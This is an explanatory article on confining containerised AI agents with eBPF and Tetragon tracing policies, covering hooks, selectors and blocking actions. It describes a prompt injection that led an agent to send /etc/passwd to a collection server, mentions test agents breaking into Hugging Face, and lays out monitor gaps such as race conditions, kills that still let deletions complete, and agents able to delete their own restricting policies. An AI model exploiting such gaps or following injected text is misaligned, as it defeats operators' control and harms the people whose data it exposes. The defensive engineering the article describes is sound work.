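# Kernel-Level Enforcement for Containerised AI Agents with eBPF and Tetragon

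## Containers, the Linux kernel and AI agents

Kernel-level enforcement restricts an AI agent through the operating system it runs on. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and acts on the results. On a server, the agent usually runs on Linux, often inside a container, and can reach files, other programs and the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Since 2014, Linux has included eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Tetragon, an open-source security tool from the Cilium project, uses eBPF to record what programs do and to stop actions that a rule forbids.

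Most attempts to keep agents within bounds work on the model, through training, instructions in the prompt or classifiers that screen its input. Narasimha (2026) argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for running agents safely on clusters, that these measures make misbehaviour less likely but guarantee nothing, so limits must hold even when an attacker controls the agent completely. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gives operators a reason to want limits outside the model.

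### From a request to a system call

The harness is the software around the model that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presents an eBPF monitoring tool for agents, says that agents usually consist of a model, a set of tools and a control loop that carries prompts and tool calls between them.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tests. The model produces text that names a tool, here a shell, and supplies a command such as `python run_tests.py > results.txt`. The harness may check the command against a list of permitted commands or ask the user to approve it. If the command passes, the harness starts the shell, Bash, with `execve`, a system call. System calls are the requests that programs make to the kernel. Bash creates `results.txt` with `openat`, and a second `execve` starts Python, which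 opens the script with `openat` and reads it. Depending on its code, the script may then launch a compiler with another `execve`, or open a network connection with `socket` and `connect`. When the work ends, the harness collects the output and adds it to the model's next input.

A filter on tool calls can check only the command string, which may name a script without showing what it does, and the agent may have just written that script itself. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a request to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", which can lead to a series of calls that read files and start the compiler `gcc` and Python. In another example, a monitor in the harness logs a successful "execute script" call while a monitor in the kernel logs a Bash process writing to a file. They add that a rule written for one program, such as `git`, fails when the agent uses `curl` and Bash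 to do something similar. A kernel rule can apply to opening a file or making a connection, regardless of which program does it.

The kernel's record is limited in a different way, because it holds paths, addresses and process numbers but not the reasons for an agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a prompt injection, which is text that redirects an agent when the agent reads it. They told an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, and sent it to a collection server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed the result to a second language model, which flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated task. Reading `/etc/passwd` would not have revealed the attack by itself, because ordinary Linux programs routinely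 open that file to look up user names.

Zheng and colleagues call a stream of system events without the model's instructions "meaningless noise". That may be fair for diagnosis, but it seems too strong for enforcement, since a kernel rule that permits connections only to known servers would have blocked the upload without any information about why the agent attempted it.

### Containers and Kubernetes

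A container is a set of ordinary Linux processes that the kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine. Namespaces limit what those processes can see by giving them their own process list, file tree and network interfaces. Control groups, or cgroups, cap how much memory and processor time they can use. The processes make their system calls to the same kernel as every other container on the machine, whereas a virtual machine runs its own kernel.

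The shared kernel makes the eBPF approach convenient, because one program in the kernel can cover every container on the machine without changing what is inside them. It is also the weak point, because a single kernel vulnerability is enough for code to escape from a standard container, as Narasimha notes. In their paper on *ClawLess*, a security framework for agents, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count 37 catalogued vulnerabilities in standard Docker containers over ten years, five of them with a severity above 9 on a ten-point scale. They count one in containers that put a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the application and the real kernel. The comparison is rough, since the number of reported vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people have looked for them.

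Operators with many containers usually hand them to Kubernetes, which runs them across a group of machines, the cluster. Each machine is a node. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, one or more containers placed together on one node. An operator describes the desired pods as objects and submits them to a central API server, and Kubernetes then starts, moves and replaces pods to match. Because individual pods come and go, other objects refer to them by labels, which are key–value tags such as `app.kubernetes.io/component: agent-sandbox`. (Kubernetes also has "namespaces", but these are named divisions of a cluster and have nothing to do with the kernel feature.)

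Add-ons can define new types of object, called custom resources, which the API server stores alongside the built-in types. Narasimha's design depends on them. A `Sandbox` resource, from a Kubernetes community project, describes an isolated environment for code written by a model, and in Narasimha's example it carries the label above. Another custom resource, the Tetragon tracing policy, specifies what Tetragon watches for and how it responds. The example policy selects pods with the same label and makes Tetragon kill any process in them that opens the location where Kubernetes keeps access tokens.

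### How eBPF runs programs inside the kernel

Before eBPF, a developer could add a behaviour to the kernel in two ways. One was to persuade the Linux community to change the source code, then wait years for the new version to spread. The other was to write a kernel module, which any new release might break and which could corrupt the running kernel. *eBPF Documentation*, the introduction on eBPF's community site, presents eBPF as a third way.

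The developer writes a program, usually in a form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, which isn't specific to any processor. A loading library passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call. The kernel's verifier checks it, and a second compiler inside the kernel translates it into machine instructions, so that it runs about as fast as the kernel's native code. The kernel then makes the program's memory read-only, and if anything later tries to alter the program, the kernel crashes rather than run the altered version. The final step, described in *SafeBPF* (2024), is to attach the program to its hook, the point in the kernel where it will run each time execution gets there.

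The choice of hook determines whether a program can prevent an action or only report it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, which sit where the kernel makes security decisions. A program attached to one runs before the sensitive operation completes and can make it fail by returning an error code. Tracepoints, which are fixed markers in the kernel, run a program after the event, so they are used for recording. Where neither exists, a kernel probe (kprobe) can attach a program to almost any kernel function. Tetragon's tracing policies name these hooks and use selectors to specify which events match.

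An eBPF program runs briefly and ends, so it stores any data it needs later in a map, a table in kernel memory that outlasts each run. Programs on different hooks can share a map, and software outside the kernel can read and write it through a system call. A monitoring tool can therefore put a list of protected files in one map, have the eBPF program check the list whenever a file is opened, and receive reports of matches through another map.

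#### The verifier

Code inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, and operators accept code from outside the kernel project there only because the verifier checks it first. The verifier works in two steps, according to *eBPF verifier*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation. It first examines the program's possible paths and rejects, for example, instructions that no path can reach. It then simulates execution along the possible paths from the first instruction, tracking what each register (a small storage slot in the processor) and each piece of the program's working memory might contain.

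Three of its inferences give the flavour:

- A program that copies a register before anything has written to it fails, because the content is unknown.
- Adding one memory address to another yields a plain number, and the program can no longer use the result as an address.
- After a test for "greater than 8", the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test succeeded and a maximum of 8 on the other.

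The verifier can use ranges like these to confirm that an access stays within the memory the program may use. To save work, it skips a branch when it has already accepted a state that covers the current one.

The program must also finish. According to *eBPF Documentation*, the verifier allows loops only when it can establish that their exit condition will become true, and it rejects programs too large or complex to analyse within set limits. The program can call only a fixed list of helper functions, which varies with the type of program. These restrictions partly explain why rules that run in the kernel tend to be short checks of a path, an address or a process identity against a list.

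All of this concerns kernel safety. The same documentation states that the verifier does not inspect what a program is for. A rule can therefore pass verification even if it blocks a file the agent needs or misses the file it was meant to protect.

#### Who may load a program

Loading an eBPF program normally requires root, the administrator account, or a capability, one of the units into which Linux divides root's power. Linux 5.8 introduced a specific capability for this, `CAP_BPF`, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. Before that, the permission was part of `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which still includes it and is so broad that the manual page says it can plausibly be called "the new root". Administrators can also let unprivileged processes use a reduced version of eBPF.

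An agent whose container holds these capabilities has the same kind of access to the kernel as the tool meant to restrain it. Narasimha's example sandbox runs as an ordinary user and drops every capability.

### Seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock

Linux could confine programs long before Tetragon, and three of the existing mechanisms are often mentioned alongside it. Seccomp filters system calls by their number and raw arguments. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it cannot follow a pointer to the data behind an argument, so it can block a program from opening any file but cannot filter by which file is being opened. AppArmor confines a program to the files, network access and capabilities listed in a profile, and either blocks or only reports anything else (Kubernetes, *Restrict a Container's Access to Resources with AppArmor*). Landlock lets any process, even an unprivileged one,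 restrict its own access to files, network ports and, in recent versions, capabilities and namespaces; neither the process nor its future children can lift the restriction (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*).

Landlock, AppArmor, seccomp and eBPF tools differ in who applies them. A harness can apply Landlock to itself before it runs the first command, while AppArmor and seccomp profiles generally come from whoever configures the container. An eBPF tool works from outside the container and can take new rules while the agent is running. An operator can use all of them on the same pod. The kernel documentation warns against relying on seccomp alone, because it describes system call filtering as a tool for sandbox developers that reduces the kernel's exposed surface, not as a complete sandbox.

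### What the agent might do, and what has to be trusted

How useful a kernel rule is depends on what one assumes about the agent. In the mildest case, the agent makes a mistake. Narasimha describes an agent that makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the real fault is in a database. On a single machine, the counterpart would be a clean-up command that deletes the wrong directory. If the kernel refuses a command, such an agent may well try another, as agents do when a step fails, but nobody is steering it towards the forbidden act.

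An attacker who controls one workload in a cluster can attempt prompt injection by writing a log line that instructs any agent reading it to shut down another service. Narasimha cautiously assumes that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every later tool call and argument, so only the agent's permissions and the controls around it limit the damage.

Lu and colleagues go further and treat the agent as hostile from the start. They assume that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and "will eventually be lured to become malicious". These are design premises, not findings, and they are useful because a control that holds under them does not depend on a prediction about the model.

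The two works differ on whether to trust the kernel. Narasimha trusts it, along with the container runtime, the Kubernetes control plane and the engines that apply policy, but distrusts the model, the agent process, everything the agent reads and the code it generates. Lu and colleagues treat the host kernel as something to protect because its code contains vulnerabilities. They trust a smaller layer in front of it, though they concede that no trusted component is flawless in practice.

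Narasimha's position holds for enforcement through eBPF, because the rules run inside the kernel they guard, and code that takes over the kernel also takes over the rules. eBPF has had flaws of its own, and *SafeBPF* counts the vulnerabilities reported in eBPF components between 2010 and 2023. Microsoft's guidance for its Kubernetes service tells customers who run mutually hostile workloads to "only trust a hypervisor", the software that separates virtual machines. Kernel rules therefore seem well suited to an agent that makes mistakes, or to one redirected by an attacker who has no working kernel exploit. If the agent might have such an exploit, operators also need a barrier such as gVisor or Kata, which puts another kernel between the agent and the host kernel.

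The component that loads the policies needs the same trust as the kernel, and so does every account that may change them. This matters in practice for the agents Narasimha considers, because they administer clusters. If such an agent's Kubernetes account can edit tracing policies, the agent can delete the rule that restricts it, so the operator has to withhold that permission for the rules to offer much protection.

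## How a tracing policy observes processes, files and connections

Tracing policies, which an agent must not be able to edit, are short files in YAML, the plain-text format that Kubernetes uses for its objects. Operators can add and remove them while Tetragon runs, either with the Kubernetes command `kubectl`, which needs a cluster, or with Tetragon's own command-line tool, `tetra`, which doesn't. Tetragon can also load policies at start-up, with or without a cluster. According to *Tracing Policy*, a chapter of Tetragon's documentation, each method manages only its own policies, so removing a policy with `kubectl` leaves a copy loaded with `tetra` in force.

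### The fields of a policy

A policy specifies a hook, the arguments to read there, the conditions an event must meet and the action to take. Tetragon's introductory example kills any process that opens the file `/tmp/tetragon`. The version below adds comments and omits an argument the rule doesn't use.

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1   # version of the policy format
kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
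  name: "fd-install"             # any name Kubernetes accepts
spec:
  kprobes:                       # type of hook
  - call: "fd_install"           # kernel function to attach to
    syscall: false               # internal function, not a system call
    args:
    - index: 1                   # second argument (counting starts at 0)
      type: "file"               # the kernel's record of an open file
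    selectors:
    - matchArgs:                 # condition
      - index: 1
        operator: "Equal"
        values: ["/tmp/tetragon"]
      matchActions:              # response
      - action: Sigkill
```

When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a number, the file descriptor, which the program uses for later reads and writes. The function `fd_install` takes this number and the kernel's record of the file as arguments, and enters the number in the process's table of open files. The policy must declare the type of each argument it uses so that Tetragon's eBPF program can interpret the data. For the type `file`, Tetragon extracts the full path, and the `Equal` operator compares it with the listed value.

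`Sigkill` ends the process. If a policy specifies no action, Tetragon applies `Post`, which sends an event to its user-space software. With the example policy loaded, running `cat /tmp/tetragon` produces one event each for the start of `cat`, the opening of the file and the exit, which is marked SIGKILL.

Besides paths, a policy can capture the data a program passes to `write`, up to 4,096 bytes by default, or up to 327,360 bytes on Linux 5.4 or later if the policy sets `maxData`. For `read`, Tetragon has to copy the data when the call returns, because the kernel hasn't filled the buffer before then. A policy can also use a `resolve` field to read values inside kernel data structures. For example, on the hook that runs when a program is about to start, `mm.owner.real_parent.comm` gives the short name of the parent process.

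A policy can also report a function's return value, which shows whether an agent's attempt to read a protected file succeeded.

### Types of hook

The `kprobes` line attaches the rule to an internal kernel function, which kernel developers may rename or change in any release. For example, according to the Tetragon 1.7.0 release notes from April 2026, Linux 6.9 renamed `security_bpf_map_alloc` to `security_bpf_map_create`, and policies that hook `security_path_truncate`, which runs when a program shortens a file, have a compatibility problem from Linux 6.2 onwards. Operators therefore need to retest their policies before moving nodes to a new kernel.

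System calls are easier because their names rarely change. The kernel's name for `write` differs between processors (`__x64_sys_write` on Intel and AMD, `__arm64_sys_write` on ARM), but Tetragon's *Hook points* recommends leaving out the prefix and using `sys_write` in the policy.

Tetragon 1.7 also added support for fentry, a way to attach to kernel functions that has less overhead than a kprobe. According to Isovalent, the company that created Tetragon, fentry is suitable only for monitoring because rules that stop an action still need kprobes.

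Tracepoints are more stable because kernel developers deliberately place them in the source code and keep them steady across versions, but they exist only at the points those developers chose. Tetragon can attach to a tracepoint in the ordinary way or as a "raw" tracepoint, which skips a layer of processing and gives access to the original arguments. For instance, a raw tracepoint on `sched_process_exec` provides the path and permissions of the program that has just started.

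LSM hooks suit enforcement best, but the kernel must support eBPF programs on them and include `bpf` in its list of active security modules. If `bpf` isn't listed, the operator has to change the boot configuration and restart the machine. Where that is impractical, a policy can use a kprobe on the matching `security_` function, which runs at nearly the same point in the kernel. Those functions are the kernel's wrappers around LSM hooks, so the two examples from the release notes suggest that LSM hooks aren't perfectly stable either.

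A uprobe attaches to a function inside an ordinary program. In Tetragon's example, a policy attaches to `readline`, the function in `/bin/bash` that reads what a user types, and reports lines that start with "sudo". This policy would capture little of an AI agent's activity, because a harness usually passes Bash the whole command at launch and Bash calls `readline` only for interactive input. A uprobe also depends on the version of the program and covers only the file it names, so another shell needs its own rule. A related type of probe, USDT, uses markers that developers build into a program, and Tetragon reads up to five arguments from each.

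Tetragon requires Linux 4.19 or later and BTF, a description of the kernel's data structures that lets an eBPF program find the right fields. Its *FAQ* adds that some features don't work on older kernels and recommends the most recent stable kernel.

### Reading arguments at the system call or deeper in the kernel

System calls are a poor place to read file names and program names, even though every request an agent makes passes through them. A program passes such a name as a pointer, which is the address of the text in its own memory, and it can change that text until the kernel copies it.

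*Secure Tracing and Race Conditions*, from the documentation of Tracee, another eBPF monitoring tool, gives the example of a program that calls `execve` with the path `/bin/ls`. The monitor reads and reports that path, but if the program changes it before the kernel uses it, the kernel can start `/bin/bash` while the log shows `/bin/ls`. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Tracee addresses it by reading the data at LSM hooks, where the kernel makes its own check. Tetragon's documentation mentions TOCTOU among the problems that policy authors need kernel knowledge to avoid, and version 1.7 added a specific warning about hooking system calls.

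Even if nobody tampers with it, the path passed to a system call may not identify the file by itself. It may be a relative path such as `../config`, which depends on the current directory, or a symbolic link that points elsewhere. By the time `fd_install` or the LSM hook `file_open` runs, the kernel has found the actual file, and Tetragon reads the path from the kernel's record of that file.

Hooking a shared function deeper in the kernel also improves coverage, because one hook can cover all the entry points that lead to it. Several system calls can open a file, and processors that run both 64-bit and 32-bit programs have a separate entry point for each kind. Tetragon translates a name such as `sys_dup` into the 64-bit version only, so a policy on system calls must also list `i386/sys_dup` to cover 32-bit programs.

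System call hooks are still useful for checking plain numbers, such as flags, which don't have the pointer problem. But `write` receives a file descriptor and no path, so a rule that depends on a file's name should hook a function deeper in the kernel.

Tetragon can read a file's full path from the kernel's `file` record. Some kernel functions instead receive a `dentry`, a smaller record that gives the path only within one mount (a separately attached part of the file tree). Containers use many mounts, so a rule that reads a `dentry` can confuse files with the same path in different mounts. A hook that supplies a `file` record avoids this.

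### Selectors and their limits

Without selectors, a hook produces an event every time it runs. A hook on file opening, for example, would report every library and configuration file that any program on the node loads. Selectors let the eBPF program discard unwanted events in the kernel, before Tetragon spends time copying them to user space.

Each filter in a selector compares one property of the event:

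| Filter | What it compares | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `matchArgs` | Arguments of the hooked function | 4 values; for file paths, 8 on Linux 5.3 or later and 2 before |
| `matchData` | Fields in the kernel's record of the current process | None documented |
| `matchReturnArgs` | The function's return value | None documented |
| `matchPIDs` | Process number | None documented |
| `matchBinaries` | Path of the running program | No limit on values |
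| `matchParentBinaries` | Path of the parent program | Off by default |
| `matchNamespaces` | Kernel namespaces of the process | 4 values per namespace; 10 namespaces on Linux 5.3 or later, 4 before |
| `matchCapabilities` | Capabilities the process holds | One capability set per filter |
| `matchNamespaceChanges` | Namespaces that changed since the program started | None documented |
| `matchCapabilityChanges` | Capabilities that changed since the program started | None documented |

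A hook can have up to five selectors. Older copies of the documentation listed limits of eight selectors per hook and one value per argument filter, and contributors corrected both figures for version 1.7. One of those contributors, puwun (2026), gives the limits on file paths in a follow-up correction, along with maximum text lengths of 256 characters for a `Prefix` condition and 128 for `Postfix`, which compares the end of the text. A later change in the same release added a limit on `matchBinaries` filters per selector to the formal definition of the policy format, so the installed version's definition is the safest reference.

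The limits matter most for agents that are allowed to access only a few locations. A list of eight files fits in one filter, but a project with dozens of sensitive files needs to keep them in a common directory that a `Prefix` condition can cover.

#### How conditions combine

All filters in a selector must match. If a filter lists several values for an operator such as `Equal` or `In`, matching one of them is enough. Tetragon checks the selectors in order and applies only the action of the first one that matches.

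A companion example to Tetragon's *Selectors* page uses the order of selectors to make an exception. The policy hooks the `mount` system call. Its first selector matches the program `/usr/bin/mount` and has the action `NoPost`, which suppresses the event. The second has no filters, so it matches every other call and posts an event, and the log shows only mounts by other programs. If the operator swapped the selectors, the one without filters would match every call first, and the exception would never apply.

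Small formatting errors can change a policy's logic. In YAML, a dash starts a new list item, so a misplaced dash can turn two filters of one selector into two selectors. A rule meant to match `cat` opening `/etc/shadow` would then match anything `cat` does at that hook, as well as any program opening `/etc/shadow`. If the action is `Sigkill`, the mistake can kill processes the rule was not meant to match.

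Tetragon 1.7 can also evaluate conditions written in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for logical expressions. It compiles the expression to eBPF, so the check still runs inside the kernel. This helps with conditions that the fixed filters can't express.

#### Following what an agent starts

`matchBinaries` can cover a program's descendants if the policy sets `followChildren: true`. In the documentation's example, a policy follows `/usr/sbin/sshd` and its children to record what users write to the console in remote login sessions. An operator could follow the harness in the same way, along with every shell, compiler and script it launches. Tetragon doesn't match children that were already running when the policy was loaded, so the operator should load the policy before the agent starts. At most 64 `matchBinaries` sections can use the setting.

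`matchParentBinaries`, new in Tetragon 1.7, allows a rule to match a program based on its parent, such as curl when Bash started it. This requires a table of parent programs, which Tetragon keeps only if the operator sets `--parents-map-enabled`. Tetragon's list of settings shows this as off by default.

For `matchNamespaceChanges`, Tetragon records a process's kernel namespaces when its program starts and compares them with the current ones at the hook. An ordinary build or test run rarely changes them, but an attempt to leave a container may, so a rule that matches on such changes should produce few false alarms in an agent's pod.

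### Processes

Process events need no policy. A basic installation records a `process_exec` event whenever a program starts and a `process_exit` event when it ends. Tetragon's *Concepts* shows the event for `curl` that Bash started in a pod named `xwing`. Shortened, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "process_exec": {
    "process": {
      "exec_id": "Z2tl...Njk5",
      "pid": 52699,
      "binary": "/usr/bin/curl",
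      "pod": { "namespace": "default", "name": "xwing" }
    },
    "parent": {
      "pid": 52699,
      "binary": "/bin/bash",
      "pod": { "namespace": "default", "name": "xwing" }
    }
  }
}
```

The full event also records the node's name, the time, and the process's user ID, working directory, command-line arguments and start time. It includes the pod's labels and container image too. The image entry has a digest, a fingerprint of the image's contents, so an investigator can identify the exact image the agent was using.

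Both programs have the process number 52699 because Bash replaced itself with `curl` instead of creating a second process, as shells often do when they have one command to run. Linux also reuses process numbers over time, so Tetragon's events include an `exec_id`, which encodes the node's name, a time in nanoseconds and the process number. The times in the two identifiers differ by about 3.4 milliseconds, the interval between the start of Bash and the start of `curl`. Each event also includes the parent's identifier, so an investigator can follow the chain back from `curl` to whatever launched the shell.

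For an AI agent, the arguments may be the most useful field. In the example, the parent's arguments are `-c` and the complete `curl` command. If a harness runs commands through `bash -c`, the log therefore contains each command as the model wrote it, without any change to the harness. When a command runs a script, the arguments don't show the script's contents, and a filter on tool calls has the same limit. However, later events show which programs the script started.

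Command lines sometimes contain passwords, and an agent may well put a token in one. Before Tetragon writes an event, it can redact text that matches patterns the operator has to supply, for example by turning `--password=foo` into `--password=*****`. Version 1.7 can also add a program's environment variables to the event. Developers often keep access keys for model providers in these variables, so an operator who turns this on should set up redaction at the same time.

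### Files

The documentation's `lsm-file-open` policy observes attempts to open files. It uses the LSM hook `file_open`, which runs when a process asks to open a file, and reads the hook's first argument as a `file`. Its selector matches when the program is `/usr/bin/cat` and the path is either `/etc/passwd` or `/etc/shadow`, which holds password hashes. The selector has no action, so a match produces an event and the kernel proceeds as usual.

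Restricting the example to `cat` limits the number of events it produces. An agent can switch to another program, however, so a rule for an agent should leave out `matchBinaries`. Widening the path with a `Prefix` condition on `/etc` is less attractive because the rule would then match every file in that directory, including some that ordinary programs read each time they start.

A rule on opening files also misses reads by a process that inherited the open file from its parent or received it from another process. The file-monitoring policy in Tetragon's getting-started guide covers this with `security_file_permission`, a function that the kernel calls on reads and writes. Its second argument is 4 for a read and 2 for a write, so an operator can let an agent read a configuration directory freely and have Tetragon report only changes. The policy also hooks `security_mmap_file`, because a program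 can map a file into its memory and then use the contents without calling `read`. It hooks `security_path_truncate` as well, because shortening a file destroys data without writing any.

This coverage adds more overhead, since the kernel may call `security_file_permission` thousands of times for a file that a program opened once. The kernel also calls the function for pipes and sockets, which Linux handles much like files. The `FileType` operator in version 1.7 can restrict a rule to regular files.

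### Connections

The guide's network policy reports TCP connections that leave the cluster. It attaches a kprobe to `tcp_connect`, which the kernel calls when a process starts a TCP connection. The central part, with comments added, is:

```yaml
  kprobes:
  - call: "tcp_connect"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "sock"               # the kernel's record of the connection
    selectors:
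    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "NotDAddr"     # destination is outside these ranges
        values:
        - "127.0.0.1"            # this machine
        - "<pod address range>"
        - "<service address range>"
```

Tetragon reads the source and destination addresses and ports from the `sock` record. `NotDAddr` matches when the destination is outside every listed range, so connections within the machine or the cluster produce no event. The function runs before the other side answers, so the event records a connection attempt rather than a completed connection.

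The policy lists addresses because the kernel doesn't have the host name at this point. When `curl` fetches a page, it first looks up the site's name through the Domain Name System (DNS) and then gives the kernel only the resulting address. Address lists are awkward for agents because an operator usually wants to permit a few named services, such as a package repository and a model provider. Large services change their addresses, and many unrelated sites can share one, so an address list tends to be out of date or too broad. A proxy or a DNS-aware network policy handles names better. The `process_exec` event may still show the name if the agent included it in a `curl` command, but not if a script opened the connection.

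The hook also covers TCP alone. DNS lookups usually travel over UDP, a simpler protocol, and need another rule or a network control.

#### Which process owns the connection

`tcp_connect` normally runs while the kernel is handling the connecting process's request, so Tetragon can attribute the event correctly. Much other network activity happens later, when the kernel may be working on behalf of a different process. Tetragon therefore hooks `sk_alloc`, which creates the socket, and records which process requested it, so that later events on that socket carry the right process ID.

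This tracking needs Linux 5.3 or later. Its table has a fixed size and drops the oldest entries when full, so a burst of new connections can cause Tetragon to attribute activity to the wrong process. Processes can also share a socket, in which case Tetragon attributes all of the socket's activity to the process that created it. An operator who only needs to know which process started a connection can avoid both problems by relying on `tcp_connect`.

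#### Local sockets

Programs on the same machine can also communicate through UNIX sockets, which have a file path in place of an address. An agent that can use one of these, `docker.sock`, controls the container system and can usually start a container with access to the whole machine. Since version 1.7, Tetragon can read these paths at `security_socket_connect` on Linux 5.11 or later and match them exactly or by prefix. For most agent pods, any connection to `docker.sock` or its counterpart `containerd.sock` would deserve an alert.

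### From the kernel to the log

Events that pass the selectors go to Tetragon's daemon, which runs outside the kernel. The daemon makes them available to connected programs such as `tetra` and writes them to a log file on the node, where ordinary log collectors can read them.

Export filters can remove events at this stage. An allowlist keeps only the events that match it, a denylist removes the events that match it, and the denylist takes precedence if both match. The filters can match on properties such as the pod's name, its labels or the policy that produced the event. They run after an event has been copied out of the kernel, so they don't reduce that overhead. They also affect only the log, so if a policy kills a process, an export filter can hide the event but can't prevent the kill. By default, Tetragon leaves out events from `kube-system`, the namespace for Kubernetes' own components.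 An operator who runs a cluster-administration agent there has to change that filter first, or the log will contain nothing about the agent.

The `Post` action can also limit repeated events inside the kernel. With `rateLimit: 5m`, Tetragon reports the same action by the same thread at most once every five minutes. But it compares only the first 40 bytes of each argument, so it can treat two files with a long shared path as the same file. Rules that protect important files work better without a rate limit.

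#### An agent's shell starts curl

Suppose an operator has loaded the network policy and a rule that reports any program that opens `/etc/shadow`. A coding agent then asks its harness to download a page from an outside site, and the harness runs `bash -c` with a `curl` command.

| Activity | Hook | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harness starts Bash | Built-in execution hook | `process_exec` for Bash reaches the log |
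| Bash replaces itself with `curl` | Built-in execution hook | `process_exec` for `curl`, with Bash as parent, reaches the log |
| `curl` opens its libraries, certificates and `/etc/resolv.conf` | `file_open` | The path doesn't match; the kernel program discards each event |
| `curl` looks up the site's address over UDP | None | No event exists |
| `curl` connects to the site on port 443 | `tcp_connect` | `process_kprobe`, with addresses and ports, reaches the log |
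| `curl` ends | Built-in exit hook | `process_exit`, with the exit status, reaches the log |

The log receives four events, unless an export filter removes any. The iximiuz Labs tutorial *Exploring Tetragon* shows the same pattern of process, connect and exit events for a `curl` command. If the page had come from another pod in the cluster, `tcp_connect` would still have run, but the kernel program would have discarded the event because the address was in an excluded range. If the file rule had covered all of `/etc`, the log would also have filled with harmless entries for files such as `/etc/resolv.conf`, which `curl` reads on nearly every run.

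## How a forbidden action is stopped

In that example, `curl` reached the outside site because the policies only reported its actions. To stop a program, the operator adds an enforcing action to the selector, and Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two kinds. `Override` returns an error instead of running the hooked function, and the program has to handle the error. A signal, usually SIGKILL, ends the process but doesn't always stop the operation under way.

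### Returning an error

Tetragon's documentation demonstrates `Override` with a policy that prevents programs from creating symbolic links to `/etc/passwd`. The policy attaches a kprobe to `sys_symlinkat`, the system call that creates such links, and sets `argError: -1`. When a program tries to create the link, the following happens:

1. The program makes the system call, and the processor enters the kernel.
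2. The kprobe at the start of `sys_symlinkat` runs Tetragon's eBPF program, which compares the link's target with `/etc/passwd`.
3. On a match, the eBPF program calls a kernel helper, `bpf_override_return`. According to eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_override_return*, the helper sends the processor to a short replacement function.
4. The replacement returns −1, and the kernel never runs the code that would create the link.
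5. The program receives error number 1, called EPERM, which most programs print as "Operation not permitted".

A rule can also override a security check deeper in the kernel, such as `security_file_permission`. The system call starts as usual, but the kernel code that called the check receives an error and returns it to the program without performing the read or write. As with monitoring, this is usually the better place for rules about files.

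#### Where Override works

Kernel developers use `bpf_override_return`, which dates from Linux 4.16, to make functions fail so they can test how the rest of the kernel handles the failure. It needs a kernel built with `CONFIG_BPF_KPROBE_OVERRIDE` and works only on functions tagged `ALLOW_ERROR_INJECTION` in the source code. Limiting it to tagged functions is sensible because skipping an arbitrary function could leave the kernel's data half updated.

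Tetragon can generally override only system calls and security check functions. The functions `fd_install` and `tcp_connect`, hooked in earlier examples, are neither, so a rule on them has to use a signal instead. Prasetya's *Tetragon 1.7 Runtime Enforcement* gives Linux 5.7 as the first version that allows overrides of the `security_` functions. The Tetragon 1.7 release notes list a fix that makes these overrides work on SUSE Linux Enterprise.

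The command `sudo tetra probe` lists the features the running kernel supports. In the sample output in Tetragon's *FAQ*, overrides and signals are available but eBPF programs on LSM hooks are not, so an operator should check each one separately. Tetragon also can't load its eBPF programs when kernel lockdown, a hardening feature that limits what even root can do to the kernel, is in "confidentiality" mode. The operator has to switch it to "integrity" mode.

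Prasetya warns that on a kernel without the override option, a policy loads normally but doesn't block or kill anything, and there is no clear error message. The claim about kills seems doubtful, because signals use a different helper, which `tetra probe` checks separately. Still, the warning is a good reason to try the forbidden action in a test pod before relying on a rule.

Some older kernels can't attach quickly to many functions at once, so Tetragon provides `NotifyEnforcer` for them. A rule on the tracepoint for all system calls notifies a second eBPF program, attached to the system calls the policy restricts, which then returns the error or sends the signal. On newer kernels, ordinary kprobes do the same with a simpler policy.

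`Override` also works on functions inside ordinary programs, through uprobes, but only on x86-64 processors.

### Ending the process

The `Sigkill` action, or the more general `Signal` action with `argSig: 9`, kills the process and all its threads. Haesbaert explains in *Signaling from within*, an article from the software company Elastic, why the forbidden operation can still complete. A process may hold locks on kernel data during a system call, and if it were killed at that moment, other processes could wait for those locks forever. Linux therefore marks the signal as pending and acts on it only when the process is about to return from the kernel to its own code.

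Tetragon's documentation illustrates the problem with `write`. Suppose a rule sends SIGKILL when a process calls `write` on a protected file. The hook runs before any data moves, and the eBPF program marks SIGKILL as pending for every thread of the process. The kernel then continues with the call, which may put the new data in the file. Before returning to the program, the kernel finds the pending signal and ends the process, so the program never receives the result of the call.

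Whether it changes depends on the filesystem. Haesbaert sent SIGKILL from eBPF during various system calls, on Linux 6.5 and 6.1, and checked what remained after the process had died:

| Operation | Btrfs | ext4, tmpfs and XFS |
|---|---|---|
| Write to a file | Took effect | Had no effect |
| Shorten a file | Took effect | Took effect |
| Delete or rename a file | Took effect | Took effect |
| Change a file's permissions | Took effect | Took effect |
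| Create a link or a device file | Took effect | Took effect |

The writes failed on ext4, tmpfs and XFS because these filesystems check for a pending kill before they start writing, which Btrfs doesn't do. Haesbaert also found that data written to a pipe, which carries output from one program to another, went through on both kernels, while `fork`, which creates a new process, did not take effect. These results depend on choices in the kernel's code and could change in a later version.

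Deletion is probably the most worrying case for an agent. If a clean-up command starts deleting a protected directory and a rule kills `rm` at the first file, the remaining files survive but the first one is gone.

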